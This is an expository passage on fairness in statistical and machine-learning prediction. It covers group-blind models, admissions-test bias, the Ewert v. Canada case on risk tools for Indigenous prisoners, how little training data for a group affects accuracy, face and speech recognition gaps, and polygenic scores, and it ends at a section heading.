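Goyal, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Opioid Use Outcomes in Minoritized Communities*, tested the extreme case of training data with nobody from the smaller group. From interviews with 539 New Yorkers aged 18 to 29 who had used heroin or misused prescription opioids, they predicted who had recently injected drugs and who had ever been in treatment. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, was high when they trained models on a random sample, but fell when they trained on men and tested on women, or trained on non-Hispanic participants and tested on Hispanic ones. The drop wasn't due to a lack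 of training data, since the training sets were similar in size (about 377 people in the random sample, 365 men and 383 non-Hispanic participants). But precision also depends on how common the outcome is, so different base rates could have caused some or all of the drop.

### Unequal selection from balanced data with correct labels

*Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) shows that a model built for accuracy may select different shares of two groups even when the groups have equally many records, the same base rate and correct labels. This happens when different features predict success in the two groups and one group's features predict it less well than the other's.

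Haider and colleagues generated artificial college applicants from a privileged and an unprivileged group. Only test scores predicted success in the privileged group, and only school grades did in the unprivileged group. Successful and unsuccessful applicants differed by an average of 10 points on their group's predictive feature. Test scores had a standard deviation of 2 around these averages and grades had one of 5, so grades separated successful from unsuccessful applicants less clearly. The researchers then trained a group-blind model using naive Bayes, a simple method.

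| Share who would succeed, in each group | Selected: privileged | Selected: unprivileged | False positive rate: privileged | False positive rate: unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.1% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 49.4% | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| 75% | 78.3% | 85.6% | 13.6% | 61.3% |

A false positive here is an applicant whom the model selects but who would not succeed. The model selects anyone more likely than not to succeed. When the features provide little information about a person, the best estimate of their chances stays close to the base rate. The model therefore rejects most such people when the base rate is 25% and accepts most of them when it is 75%. The group with less informative features has more of these people. At a base rate of 50%, these effects cancel and the two groups' selection rates are almost equal, but their false positive rates are still far apart.

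In the extreme case, described by Garg and colleagues, scores predict success perfectly in group A but are identical for everyone in group B. If 25% of each group would succeed, the most accurate rule admits 25% of A and nobody from B. If 75% would succeed, it admits 75% of A and all of B.

The gap widens when the number of places is fixed, and it then appears even at a base rate of 50%. Haider and colleagues tested a case with places for only a tenth of all applicants, in which half of each group would succeed. The model selected 17.3% of the privileged group and 2.7% of the other, because nearly all its most confident predictions were about privileged applicants.

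The size of the effect depends on the method. With a base rate of 25%, a decision tree selected 21.7% of both groups, although its false positive rates were still 2% for one group and 9% for the other. When grades were as informative as test scores, naive Bayes selected nearly equal shares. So, at least in these simulations, a difference in which features matter is not enough to produce the effect unless one group is also harder to predict.

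Haider and colleagues argue that this is common in practice because model designers tend to choose features that work for people like themselves. Their evidence from COMPAS is weak. When they predicted reoffending from one feature at a time, the widest accuracy gap was for the number of juvenile felonies, which gave 61% accuracy for white defendants and 50% for Black defendants. But in the COMPAS records that Chouldechova used, always guessing the more common outcome in each group, without using any features, would be right for 61% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants. The gap may therefore reflect little more than different base rates.

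### What admissions tests show

Psychologists were studying this problem in educational and employment tests long before machine learning became common. In 1968 T. Anne Cleary proposed a definition of test bias that became standard: a test is biased for a group if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for that group. To check, researchers fit a line predicting college grades from test scores in each group and compare the lines. Cleary did this for Black and white students at three integrated American colleges. At two of them the lines did not differ significantly. At the third, a single line for both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

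Later studies, many of them by the College Board, which owns the SAT admissions test, have often found the same pattern. A common line fitted to all students tends to over-predict Black students' first-year grades and slightly under-predict women's. The over-prediction for Black students is evidence against the simple idea that a test developed mainly on white students underrates everyone else. Predictions from high school grades alone tend to exceed Black students' actual college grades by even more, so the problem isn't limited to tests. A college that corrected for the error would lower its predictions for Black applicants, much as adding race to credit scores would widen the gap that Bakker and colleagues measured.

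The research distinguishes *differential prediction*, in which the lines differ, from *differential validity*, in which the correlation between score and outcome differs. The two are easily confused because a correlation depends on more than the slope. If β is the slope, σₓ the standard deviation of the scores and σₑ the standard deviation of the outcomes around the line, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\beta\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

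Suppose both groups have a slope of 2 and a variance of 4 around the line, but the scores have a variance of 1 in A and only 0.25 in B. The correlation is then 0.71 in A and 0.45 in B, although the same line fits both groups. Suppose instead that B's scores have a variance of 1, its slope is 1 and its variance around the line is 1. Its correlation is then 0.71, the same as A's, yet a line fitted to A would be badly wrong for B. Admissions tests have tended to show somewhat lower correlations for Black students than for white students, and to over-predict Black students' performance. The tests may therefore rank Black students less accurately without underestimating their performance on average.

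Over-prediction has several possible causes. Black students may face money troubles, weaker preparation or a hostile campus that the score doesn't capture. Noise in the scores can also cause over-prediction when one group has a lower average, because a high score in that group is more likely to be partly luck. Cleary's definition uses college grades as the standard, so if lecturers marked Black students too harshly, an accurate test would appear to over-predict.

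The statistical checks have limits too. Herman Aguinis and colleagues argued in 2010 that the usual checks often miss real differences in slope and can exaggerate differences in intercept. Robert Thorndike pointed out in 1971 that a test can meet Cleary's standard and still select fewer people from a lower-scoring group than would succeed. This happens when the groups differ more in scores than in later performance.

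### Risk tools and Indigenous prisoners in Canada

A dispute over whether risk scores are valid for a particular group reached the Supreme Court of Canada in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools used by the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised was designed to detect psychopathy but was also used to judge the risk of reoffending. The other four estimate the risk of particular kinds of reoffending: violent for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, sexual and violent for Static-99, and sexual for the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender.

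Ewert argued that researchers had developed and tested these tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown them to work for Indigenous prisoners. The tools might not work for them if, for example, police watch Indigenous communities more closely. The same conduct could then lead to more convictions, which would make a long record weaker evidence of future crime. Prison officials had considered scores from some of the tools when deciding on Ewert's security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

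He first complained in April 2000. The prison service acknowledged that questions remained about the tools and said it would get an independent opinion, but did not. In 2005 it closed his grievance and told him it was reviewing its assessment tools. Federal courts dismissed a first challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because of that review. By the time of the later trial, there was no evidence that the service had completed the review.

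At that trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools probably worked differently to some degree for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the effect was tolerable or profound. An expert for the government, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the judge found her evidence of little help. A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders. Hart discounted it, in part because the sample was small. The judge found for Ewert in 2015, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2016 because Ewert had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results.

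The Supreme Court of Canada ruled, by seven votes to two, that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The service had known of credible doubts about the tools for years and could feasibly have done the research, but it kept using them without checking. Ewert did not have to prove that the scores were wrong. The service had already tested some other tools on Indigenous offenders and stopped using them for that group. The court said that to keep using the five tools, the service must at least study whether and how much their accuracy varied by culture. Depending on the results, it might have to modify the tools or stop using them for Indigenous prisoners. The majority also noted that an inaccurate tool could underestimate risk and so endanger the public.

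The court declared that the prison service had breached its duty, but it did not find that the tools were biased, ban them, or overturn any decision about Ewert or anyone else. All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms because he had not shown that using the tools was completely unrelated to the aim of predicting risk, or that they overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenting judges thought the duty only required the service to keep accurate records, such as a correct note of a test score. Hill and Wolfe, lawyers who represented Aboriginal Legal Services in the case, argue that the ruling applies to all of the service's activities because it rests on the statute that governs them.

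### What the validation studies found

The available results differ by tool. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 White men convicted of sexual crimes. The study was done in response to the case and covers Static-99R, a revision of the Static-99, and a related tool, Static-2002R. R. Karl Hanson, one of the study's three authors, also co-developed the Static-99.

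Over ten years, the AUC of Static-99R was 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for White men. Its published risk estimates matched the rate at which Indigenous men were recorded as committing new sexual offences. Public Safety Canada concludes that there was no evidence of cultural bias and that the tool is suitable for Indigenous men. That conclusion is reasonable for the level of risk, but the lower AUC suggests that the tool may rank Indigenous men less accurately. All the men in the study had been classified as high-risk or high-need, so the results may not hold for everyone the tool is used on.

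For Static-2002R, the AUC was 0.61 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for White men, and the tool overestimated Indigenous men's risk. The summary advises against using it for Indigenous men, but their AUC comes from only 101 men. About 16% of the study's Indigenous men reoffended sexually within five years. At that rate, the 101 would include around 16 reoffenders, or somewhat more over ten years, so the AUC is very imprecise.

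*Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025) meta-analyzes a larger body of evidence, 45 studies with 86,409 people in several countries. It covers the Hare psychopathy scales, as well as the Level of Service scales and a tool for assessing young people's risk of violence, neither of which was at issue in *Ewert*. The median correlation between score and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for the White majority. Results varied considerably between studies, and some evidence suggested that the Level of Service scales predicted less well for Indigenous people.

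These correlations are modest for both groups, but they make it hard to argue that such tools are useless for Indigenous people. A parole board also needs to know whether a given score means the same risk in both groups, and equal correlations do not show that. The Static-99R study is more useful to a board because it checked calibration as well as ranking. But recorded reoffending depends partly on who gets caught, so heavier policing of Indigenous men could make a tool look well calibrated when it overstates how often they commit new crimes.

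### What the prison service has done since

Official recommendations for 2019–20, reproduced by the website Indigenous Watchdog, were that the prison service explain publicly how it would respond to the ruling and that independent experts test every tool it used in decisions about Indigenous offenders. Outside the federal system, British Columbia's provincial service, BC Corrections, began in 2021 giving its tools letter grades for how well they predicted reoffending among Indigenous people. Its general tool did well, but there was too little research on its tools for sexual offences and violence between partners.

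The federal service's main published effort concerns the Custody Rating Scale, which helps staff choose a new prisoner's security level and was not one of the five tools in the case. McKendy, Woodard and Keown's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) examined 5,967 Indigenous men starting new sentences and 2,023 returning to prison after losing conditional release. For men starting new sentences, the scale's AUC met the usual threshold for "good" accuracy in predicting involvement in a prison incident and "acceptable" accuracy in predicting disciplinary charges. The scale was less accurate for the returning men.

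The outcome in this study is a questionable measure of a man's own risk, because McKendy and colleagues counted incidents in which he was the victim as well as those he instigated. The scale also influences which prison a man goes to, so if incidents are more common in maximum security, a high rating could partly cause the incidents that appear to confirm it. A good AUC shows only that the scale ranks these men well.

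The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), which covers its research in 2023–24, reports that the Custody Rating Scale predicted outcomes across all the groups studied. Staff were developing a guide to help colleagues consider Indigenous prisoners' social history and strengths when setting security levels, and setting up an Indigenous advisory circle for research. The overview also says that the service was using a review of the wider literature, *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (2024), to inform its plans. That review covers 91 studies and 22 risk tools. But the overview does not mention any of the five tools in *Ewert*, or say whether the service has done the research that the court required for their continued use. In a May 2026 briefing for a parliamentary committee, the service said that it still sets security levels using assessment tools,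 staff judgement and, where applicable, psychological assessments, and that it takes Indigenous social history into account.

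## When a group has too few records

A model can predict badly for a group because the training data includes few of its members, even if every feature means the same thing for them as for everyone else. Estimates based on a handful of records are unstable, and a small group has little influence on a model that minimises the average error over all records. Collecting more records from the group helps with both problems. Giving its existing records more weight increases the group's influence but adds no information.

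### Instability and lack of influence

Suppose the true default rate for one type of borrower is 20%. A lender that estimates the rate from *n* records will typically be off by about √(0.2 × 0.8/*n*), which is 0.8 percentage points with 2,500 records and 8 points with 25. With only 25 records, the lender could easily estimate 12% or 28%. This instability is the variance part of the error, and it would be just as large if the data contained no other group.

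Influence depends on the group's share of the records instead. For two groups, the average error that training minimises is

$$\frac{n_A}{n}\,L_A(f)+\frac{n_B}{n}\,L_B(f),$$

where *L* is the average error of the model *f* within a group. If B supplies 5% of the records, a change that lowers A's error by 0.01 reduces the average even if it raises B's error by 0.18. This is why the single slope in the earlier example fitted the larger group so much better.

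A small share does no harm unless the model can fit one group better only by fitting the other worse. If the features relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups, and the model can represent that relationship, A's records help the lender predict outcomes for B. A model that uses group membership and can fit each group separately also avoids the trade-off, because multiplying B's error by 5% doesn't change which predictions make it smallest.

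But fitting a separate model for group B makes its predictions even less stable, as it did for the 20 borrowers in the earlier lending example. The next section covers genetic risk scores, where some groups have few records and the features also predict differently across groups.

### The learning curve

If the lender predicts the estimated default rate for every borrower of this type, the expected squared error is 0.16 + 0.16/*n*. The first part is irreducible and the second is variance, which shrinks as records accumulate. The error of more complicated models often follows a similar *learning curve*, though it usually falls more slowly:

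$$\text{error}=\text{floor}+a\,n^{-b}.$$

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited records of the same kind. It includes the irreducible error and any remaining model bias. The number *a* sets how much error a shortage of records adds, and *b* sets how quickly that added error falls as records are added.

Suppose A has 10,000 records, a floor of 0.10, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. Its error is 0.10 + 1/100 = 0.11. The table shows B's error for three possible floors, with the same *a* and *b*.

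| Records from B | B's floor is 0.10 | B's floor is 0.13 | B's floor is 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| 1,600 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.070 |

If both groups have the same error floor, B's error is 0.15 with 400 records and 0.125 with 1,600. Because *b* is 0.5, the lender needs four times as many records to halve the part of the error that comes from having too few records. The gap between the groups disappears when B also has 10,000 records. If B's floor is 0.13, a gap of 0.03 remains however much data the lender collects from both groups, and only better features or a better model could reduce it.

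If B's floor is 0.06, the two groups have the same error when B has 400 records. An audit that looked only for gaps in error between the groups would find nothing wrong, although more records could lower B's error by more than a third.

### How the mix of training records changes each group's error

A learning curve that counts only a group's own records ignores what the model learns from everyone else. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the total number of records:

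$$\text{error}_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g.$$

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of records from group *g*, *n* is the total, and δ is the floor. σ and τ measure how much the group depends on its own records and on the whole dataset. If the lender fits a separate model to each group, τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant and the model ignores it, σ is zero and the group's share doesn't matter. Many cases lie in between, such as when two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts. Everybody's records then help estimate the slopes, and B's own records are needed only for its intercept. With 100 records from B, uncertainty about the intercept adds only about 1% to B's irreducible error.

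It might seem that a developer who cares only about average accuracy should sample groups in proportion to their size. Rolf and colleagues show that this is generally wrong when the groups' own records matter. In the example with equal floors, 1,200 extra records from B would lower B's error by 0.025, while 1,200 more from A would lower A's by less than 0.0006. Even if A has 25 times as many people, the total benefit is nearly twice as large when the records come from B. More generally, if *γ* is a group's share of the population, the best share of the training data is proportional to

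$$(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

With *p* = 0.5 and the same σ in both groups, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the records.

Rolf and colleagues then varied each group's share in five datasets while keeping the total number of records fixed. One dataset contained photographs of animals and vehicles, and a model had to classify whether the subject of each photograph moves through the air or over land. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than a tenth of the training images. The same happened with photographs of skin lesions when fewer than a fifth came from patients aged 55 or over. Across a wide middle range of shares, overall error barely changed, but the two groups' errors changed considerably. A developer can therefore often improve predictions for one group while reducing average accuracy only slightly.

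Some groups depended on their own records more than others. For the animals and vehicles, images from the other group contributed almost nothing. In the three datasets without images (book reviews, online courses and census incomes), the total number of records mattered more. The fitted numbers are imprecise, so they are a better guide to this broad contrast than to exact targets. The researchers also used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the best mix of genres for a new dataset of 40,000. Over ten attempts, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

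Giving a small group's records extra weight helped most when the group was nearly absent, but less than starting with a good mix of records. If ten records are weighted to count as a thousand, one unusual person can distort the predictions for the whole group. Extra weight had little effect on the course and census models and made the book-review model worse.

Adding records from the wrong source can make predictions worse. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images available for training, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

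### Can small samples push predictions in one direction?

Instability would make the lender overestimate some rates and underestimate others. O'Neill and Costello (2023) argue in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* that small samples can also produce errors that consistently work against minorities.

Suppose *K* of *N* people in a sample have some outcome. If every true rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the rate is not *K*/*N* but

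$$\frac{K+1}{N+2}.$$

This formula, the *rule of succession*, moves estimates towards one half, and moves them further when the sample is small. In O'Neill and Costello's example, everyone with a certain combination of features has the outcome, but the data contain 16 such people from the majority and only 4 from the minority. The estimates are 17/18, or 0.94, for the majority and 5/6, or 0.83, for the minority. If the outcome is a high income and a lender requires an estimate of at least 90%, it will accept the majority applicants and refuse minority applicants with the same features. The problem can arise even in a large dataset, because few people share any particular combination of features.

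Four cases out of four are weaker evidence than sixteen out of sixteen, so the lower estimate isn't a mistake in the usual sense. If the assumption about the true rates is right, the estimates are correct on average. The formula also raises estimates when an outcome is rare. If nobody in the sample has the outcome, the estimate is 0.17 for a sample of 4 and 0.06 for a sample of 16. The formula therefore lowers the minority's estimates only when most similar people have the outcome.

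O'Neill and Costello also describe an effect of cutoffs. For example, a method could sort people into random groups of three and predict the outcome for all three whenever at least two have it. If 30% of people have the outcome, this method predicts it for 21.6% of them, a shortfall of 28%. If 12% have it, the method predicts it for 4%, a shortfall of 67%. The shortfall is larger in the second case because the outcome is rarer, regardless of the number of records.

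In the census data on incomes, about 30% of men and 12% of women earned more than $50,000. A random forest predicted high incomes for 17% fewer men than had them, and for 25% fewer women. The larger shortfall for women may be because they made up only a third of the records, but it may also be because high incomes were rarer among them.

In a wider test, O'Neill and Costello examined a decision tree's predictions for more than 70 subsets of the census and COMPAS data. A measure that combined the base rate with the number of rare feature combinations had a correlation with under-prediction of 0.56 in the census data and 0.85 in COMPAS. The base rate alone had similar correlations, 0.50 and 0.86. A standard decision tree also uses the plain proportion *K*/*N*, not the rule of succession. The study is therefore good evidence that models under-predict rare outcomes, but much weaker evidence that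 small samples are the reason.

### Face recognition

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recounts that error rates were highest for darker-skinned women and lowest for lighter-skinned men. Companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their programs had misclassified. According to Rolf and colleagues, this reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy. A shortage of photographs of these groups would explain that result, although the companies may also have made other improvements.

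Face recognition, which looks for the same person in different photographs, is a separate task that also has gaps between groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than 100 commercial systems, and a later NIST report still found large differences between demographic groups across algorithms, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested the effect of poor image quality using synthetic faces. False matches tended to be more common for Black people, especially Black women. As image quality fell, the gaps in false matches narrowed but the gaps in missed matches widened.

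British police make about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month in a database of some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory independently tested the algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. In some circumstances, it was also more likely to return wrong matches for certain groups.

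The differences were much larger at a lower setting, which accepts weaker matches. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports a false positive rate of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people at that setting. The size of a gap can therefore depend heavily on the cutoff. Trained staff check every match before police act on it, which reduces the risk to people wrongly matched but does not remove it.

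The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from another company. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that, at some settings, the new algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. Differences in how faces appear in photographs therefore don't make large gaps unavoidable. But the two algorithms may differ in design as well as in their training photographs, so the comparison can't show that more varied photographs closed the gap.

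### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition by the *word error rate*, which is the number of words that a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found an average rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, quotes their finding that the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Differences in vocabulary or grammar therefore could not explain the gap, which Koenecke and colleagues traced to the part of the systems that interprets sounds.

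In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial speech recognition systems, as they stood in 2022, on speakers from the Pacific Northwest reading the same list of words. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. Errors often occurred where speakers' pronunciation differed from the pattern the systems seemed to rely on, for example in whether they pronounced "cot" and "caught" the same way. However, each group had only four speakers, and one system did equally well for Black and white speakers.

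Newer models make far fewer errors, but the gaps remain. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on about 43,000 recordings, including some 26,000 of Americans reading from a common set of sentences. On those 26,000, all nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. That gap is smaller in percentage points than the one Koenecke and colleagues found, but larger in relative terms, because the error rate for Black speakers is three times the rate for white speakers instead of about twice.

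Only Whisper-large-v3, a model from OpenAI, showed no statistically significant gap between Black and white speakers, with error rates of 10.25% and 9.42%. The most accurate model had a larger gap but still made fewer errors for Black speakers. Whisper-large-v3 also did worse than a smaller version of Whisper on Indian-accented English, with an error rate of 19.0% against 13.2%. About half of its errors were words it had added, often by repeating a phrase over and over. A learning curve does not describe such failures well.

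Accent gaps also appear in systems that answer spoken questions directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of comprehension questions correctly for a voice with a General American accent and 88.1% for one with a Mandarin accent. A second commercial system scored 94.6% and 89.8%.

The gaps persist when everyone reads the same words, so a shortage of training recordings in some accents is a plausible cause. The audits did not vary the training data, though, so they cannot separate this cause from others. Scott and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that differences in audio quality can distort such comparisons.

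### When numbers were not the cause

If two groups have the same learning curve, a model trained on the same number of records from each should have the same error on both. Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, using the records of 52,499 surgical patients at a hospital in St Louis. Their models predicted who would die within 30 days and who would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The data included 39,838 white patients and 10,207 Black patients.

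The researchers discarded white patients' records until the two groups were equal in size. This is a reasonable way to check whether unequal numbers caused the gaps, though it makes little sense as a remedy because it gives the model no new information about Black patients. Balancing the groups did not remove the differences in error rates, and in several cases it widened them. With the full data, the models had missed nearly the same share of cases in both groups. After balancing, they missed a smaller share among Black patients and a larger share among white patients.

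Training a separate model for each group narrowed the differences somewhat. This suggests that some features predicted differently across groups, so patterns learned from one group did not fit the other perfectly. The comparison between men and women also suggests a problem other than too few records. There were about 26,000 of each, but every type of model missed a markedly larger share of kidney injuries in women. Part of the reason may be that fewer women had the injury (4.8%, against 7.8% of men), so fewer would have scored above a common cutoff. Tripathi and colleagues also suggest that the hospital's records lacked important social and economic information, and that doctors may record the risk factors most relevant to white men because earlier medical research concentrated on white men.

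The models in this test learned from too few deaths to make stable predictions for either group. Only 2.7% of Black patients died, which gave the models fewer than 300 deaths in that group, and discarding white patients' records left a similarly small number of deaths among white patients. The results suggest that unequal numbers are not the main cause of these gaps, but more records might still have improved the predictions for both groups.

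A small share of the data does not always mean worse predictions, as the results for Hispanic patients in Chen and colleagues' intensive-care data showed. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell in advance when a group's share matters. They trained models on a random part of each dataset, then trained them further on new sets of a fixed size, in which a group's share rose in steps from 0% to 100%.

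The effect of including a group's records in further training varied widely. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the further training included any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none from that source. Groups that were scarce in the original data did not consistently gain more from extra records, and neither did groups for which the original model performed badly.

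A better guide was how differently the model internally represented people from the two groups who had the same outcome. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The model can ignore colour, so its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many it saw during further training. But it must recognise each digit's shape, and its accuracy on digits below five dropped sharply when those digits were scarce. When the researchers further trained large, general-purpose X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing it by X-ray angle or imaging procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

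These models had already been trained on a broad range of images before the researchers changed the mix of training data, which limits how much a group's share could matter. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large. Having no examples at all can be a much harder problem. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues at MIT tested 20 training methods on a dozen datasets, Nadis reports in *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment*. Some methods helped when a group was scarce, but none helped when the data lacked a combination entirely, such as women with pneumonia.

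Results for broad categories can also hide a shortage of records from smaller groups within them. Alloula and colleagues warn that even if the balance between white and non-white patients makes no difference to a model, the balance among particular ethnic groups may matter.

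## Genetic risk scores, where both problems occur

A *polygenic score*, or genetic risk score, is a prediction of a disease or trait from a person's DNA. Researchers have built most of these scores from the records of people of European ancestry, and the scores are usually less accurate for everyone else. There are too few records from other populations, and the same DNA features can have a different relationship to the disease or trait in those populations. Using European records eases the shortage but may add patterns that don't apply to them.

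### How researchers build a score

People's DNA differs at millions of known places. Each of these is a *variant*, and because people inherit DNA from two parents, a person can carry zero, one or two copies of a particular version. A *genome-wide association study* goes through the variants one at a time, in a sample of thousands or even millions of people, and estimates how much a trait rises or falls with each extra copy. That slope becomes the variant's weight. Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, give the usual formula for the score of person *i*:

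$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{j}\beta_j\,G_{ij}$$

Here *G* is the number of copies of variant *j* that the person carries, and β is the variant's weight. Someone with two copies of a variant weighted 0.2 and one copy each of variants weighted 0.1 and −0.3 has a score of 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.2. Real scores add up hundreds to millions of variants. Most of the effects are tiny, so it takes a very large sample to tell them from chance.

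Researchers often report accuracy as *R*², the share of the variation in a trait that the score accounts for beyond basic facts such as age and sex. A score's *relative accuracy* in a population is its *R*² there divided by its *R*² among people of European ancestry.

### Who takes part in the studies

*Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* (Corpas, Pius and colleagues, 2024) reports that people of European descent made up 86.5% of participants in the GWAS Catalog, a public database of these studies, in 2023. People labelled African, a category that excludes African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans, made up 0.47%. In September 2024, a website that tracks the Catalog listed the European share as 94.48% and the Asian share as 3.96%.

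These figures count a person again in every study that uses their data. In 2021 the tracker showed almost 3.7 billion participants in the United Kingdom, which has 67 million people. Repeated use of the same European volunteers makes the imbalance look worse than it is. It also means that the number of people from other populations can grow while their share falls. About 30% of the studies in the GWAS Catalog use the UK Biobank, a research database of roughly half a million volunteers, and 70% of those studies analyse only the participants labelled European. Corpas and colleagues note that researchers regularly discard the records of about 35,000 other participants, so part of the shortage of data from other populations comes from how researchers use existing data.

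Past injustice is one reason for the imbalance. Corpas and colleagues trace some people's distrust of medical research to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. National wealth matters too. Tu and Fernandez-Rhodes (2026), in *Monitoring diversity in genome-wide association studies*, report that high-income countries, with about 17% of the world's population, have supplied 84% of participants in these studies.

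Genetic ancestry, race and social disadvantage are three different things. Genetic ancestry concerns a person's lineage, which researchers usually infer by comparing the person's DNA with other people's. It varies continuously, and Navoly, in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, describes the boundaries between ancestry groups as somewhat arbitrary. Race is a social category that overlaps with ancestry only loosely. *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, which uses data from a large, diverse American health study, found that groups based on self-identified race contained more people with unusual ancestry profiles than groups based on DNA.

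Someone in Tokyo may get an inaccurate prediction from a score built on European data without being disadvantaged in Japan. A poor white Briton's ancestry matches the data, but the score may still be less accurate for them. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and better off than the British population, and earlier research found that the effects of variants differ by age, sex and social position even among participants of British ancestry.

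### Why the weights do not carry over

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to be inherited together. Geneticists call this *linkage disequilibrium*. A variant with a strong statistical link to a disease often doesn't affect the disease itself but is a marker for a nearby variant that does. How good a marker it is depends on a population's history. Navoly explains that the people who left Africa 50,000 to 100,000 years ago went through a sharp fall in numbers, after which their descendants had less genetic diversity and longer shared stretches of DNA. The stretches are shorter in African populations, so a marker chosen in Europeans may be only weakly linked in those populations to the variant that affects the disease.

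Suppose that each copy of a causal variant raises some trait by 1 unit in both population A and population B, but the study records only a nearby variant as a stand-in. Both variants are equally common in both populations. If the correlation between the two variants is 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B, each copy of the stand-in predicts an increase of 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B. The stand-in captures 0.9², or 81%, of the variation due to the causal variant in A, but only 0.4², or 16%, in B. Using A's weight in B is worse than ignoring the stand-in, because the prediction is then off by 0.5 per copy instead of 0.4. The relationship between feature and outcome therefore differs between A and B, even though the causal variant has the same effect in both.

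Variant frequencies also matter. If a version makes up a share *p* of all copies in a population and each copy changes the trait by β, the variant usually accounts for about 2*p*(1 − *p*)β² of the trait's variance. That is 0.48β² in a population where *p* is 40% and 0.095β² in one where it is 5%, so the same effect contributes about a fifth as much variance in the second population. Studies detect common variants most easily, so a European study will tend to pick variants that are rarer elsewhere, and may miss variants that are rare in Europe but matter a great deal elsewhere.

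Alcohol is an extreme example. Saunders and colleagues tested two scores for the number of drinks people have per week, one based on about 2.4 million people of European ancestry and the other on about 161,000 of East Asian ancestry. The East Asian score worked far better in East Asian people than either score did in any other pairing of score and population, although its sample was a fifteenth of the size. This was largely due to one variant in the gene *ALDH2*. The variant strongly affects how the body handles alcohol, and it is common in people of East Asian ancestry but extremely rare in others.

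A variant's causal effect might also differ between groups. A variant that makes people smoke more would do less damage where cigarettes are hard to get, and the effects of some variants may depend on which other variants a person has. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

### How much accuracy is lost

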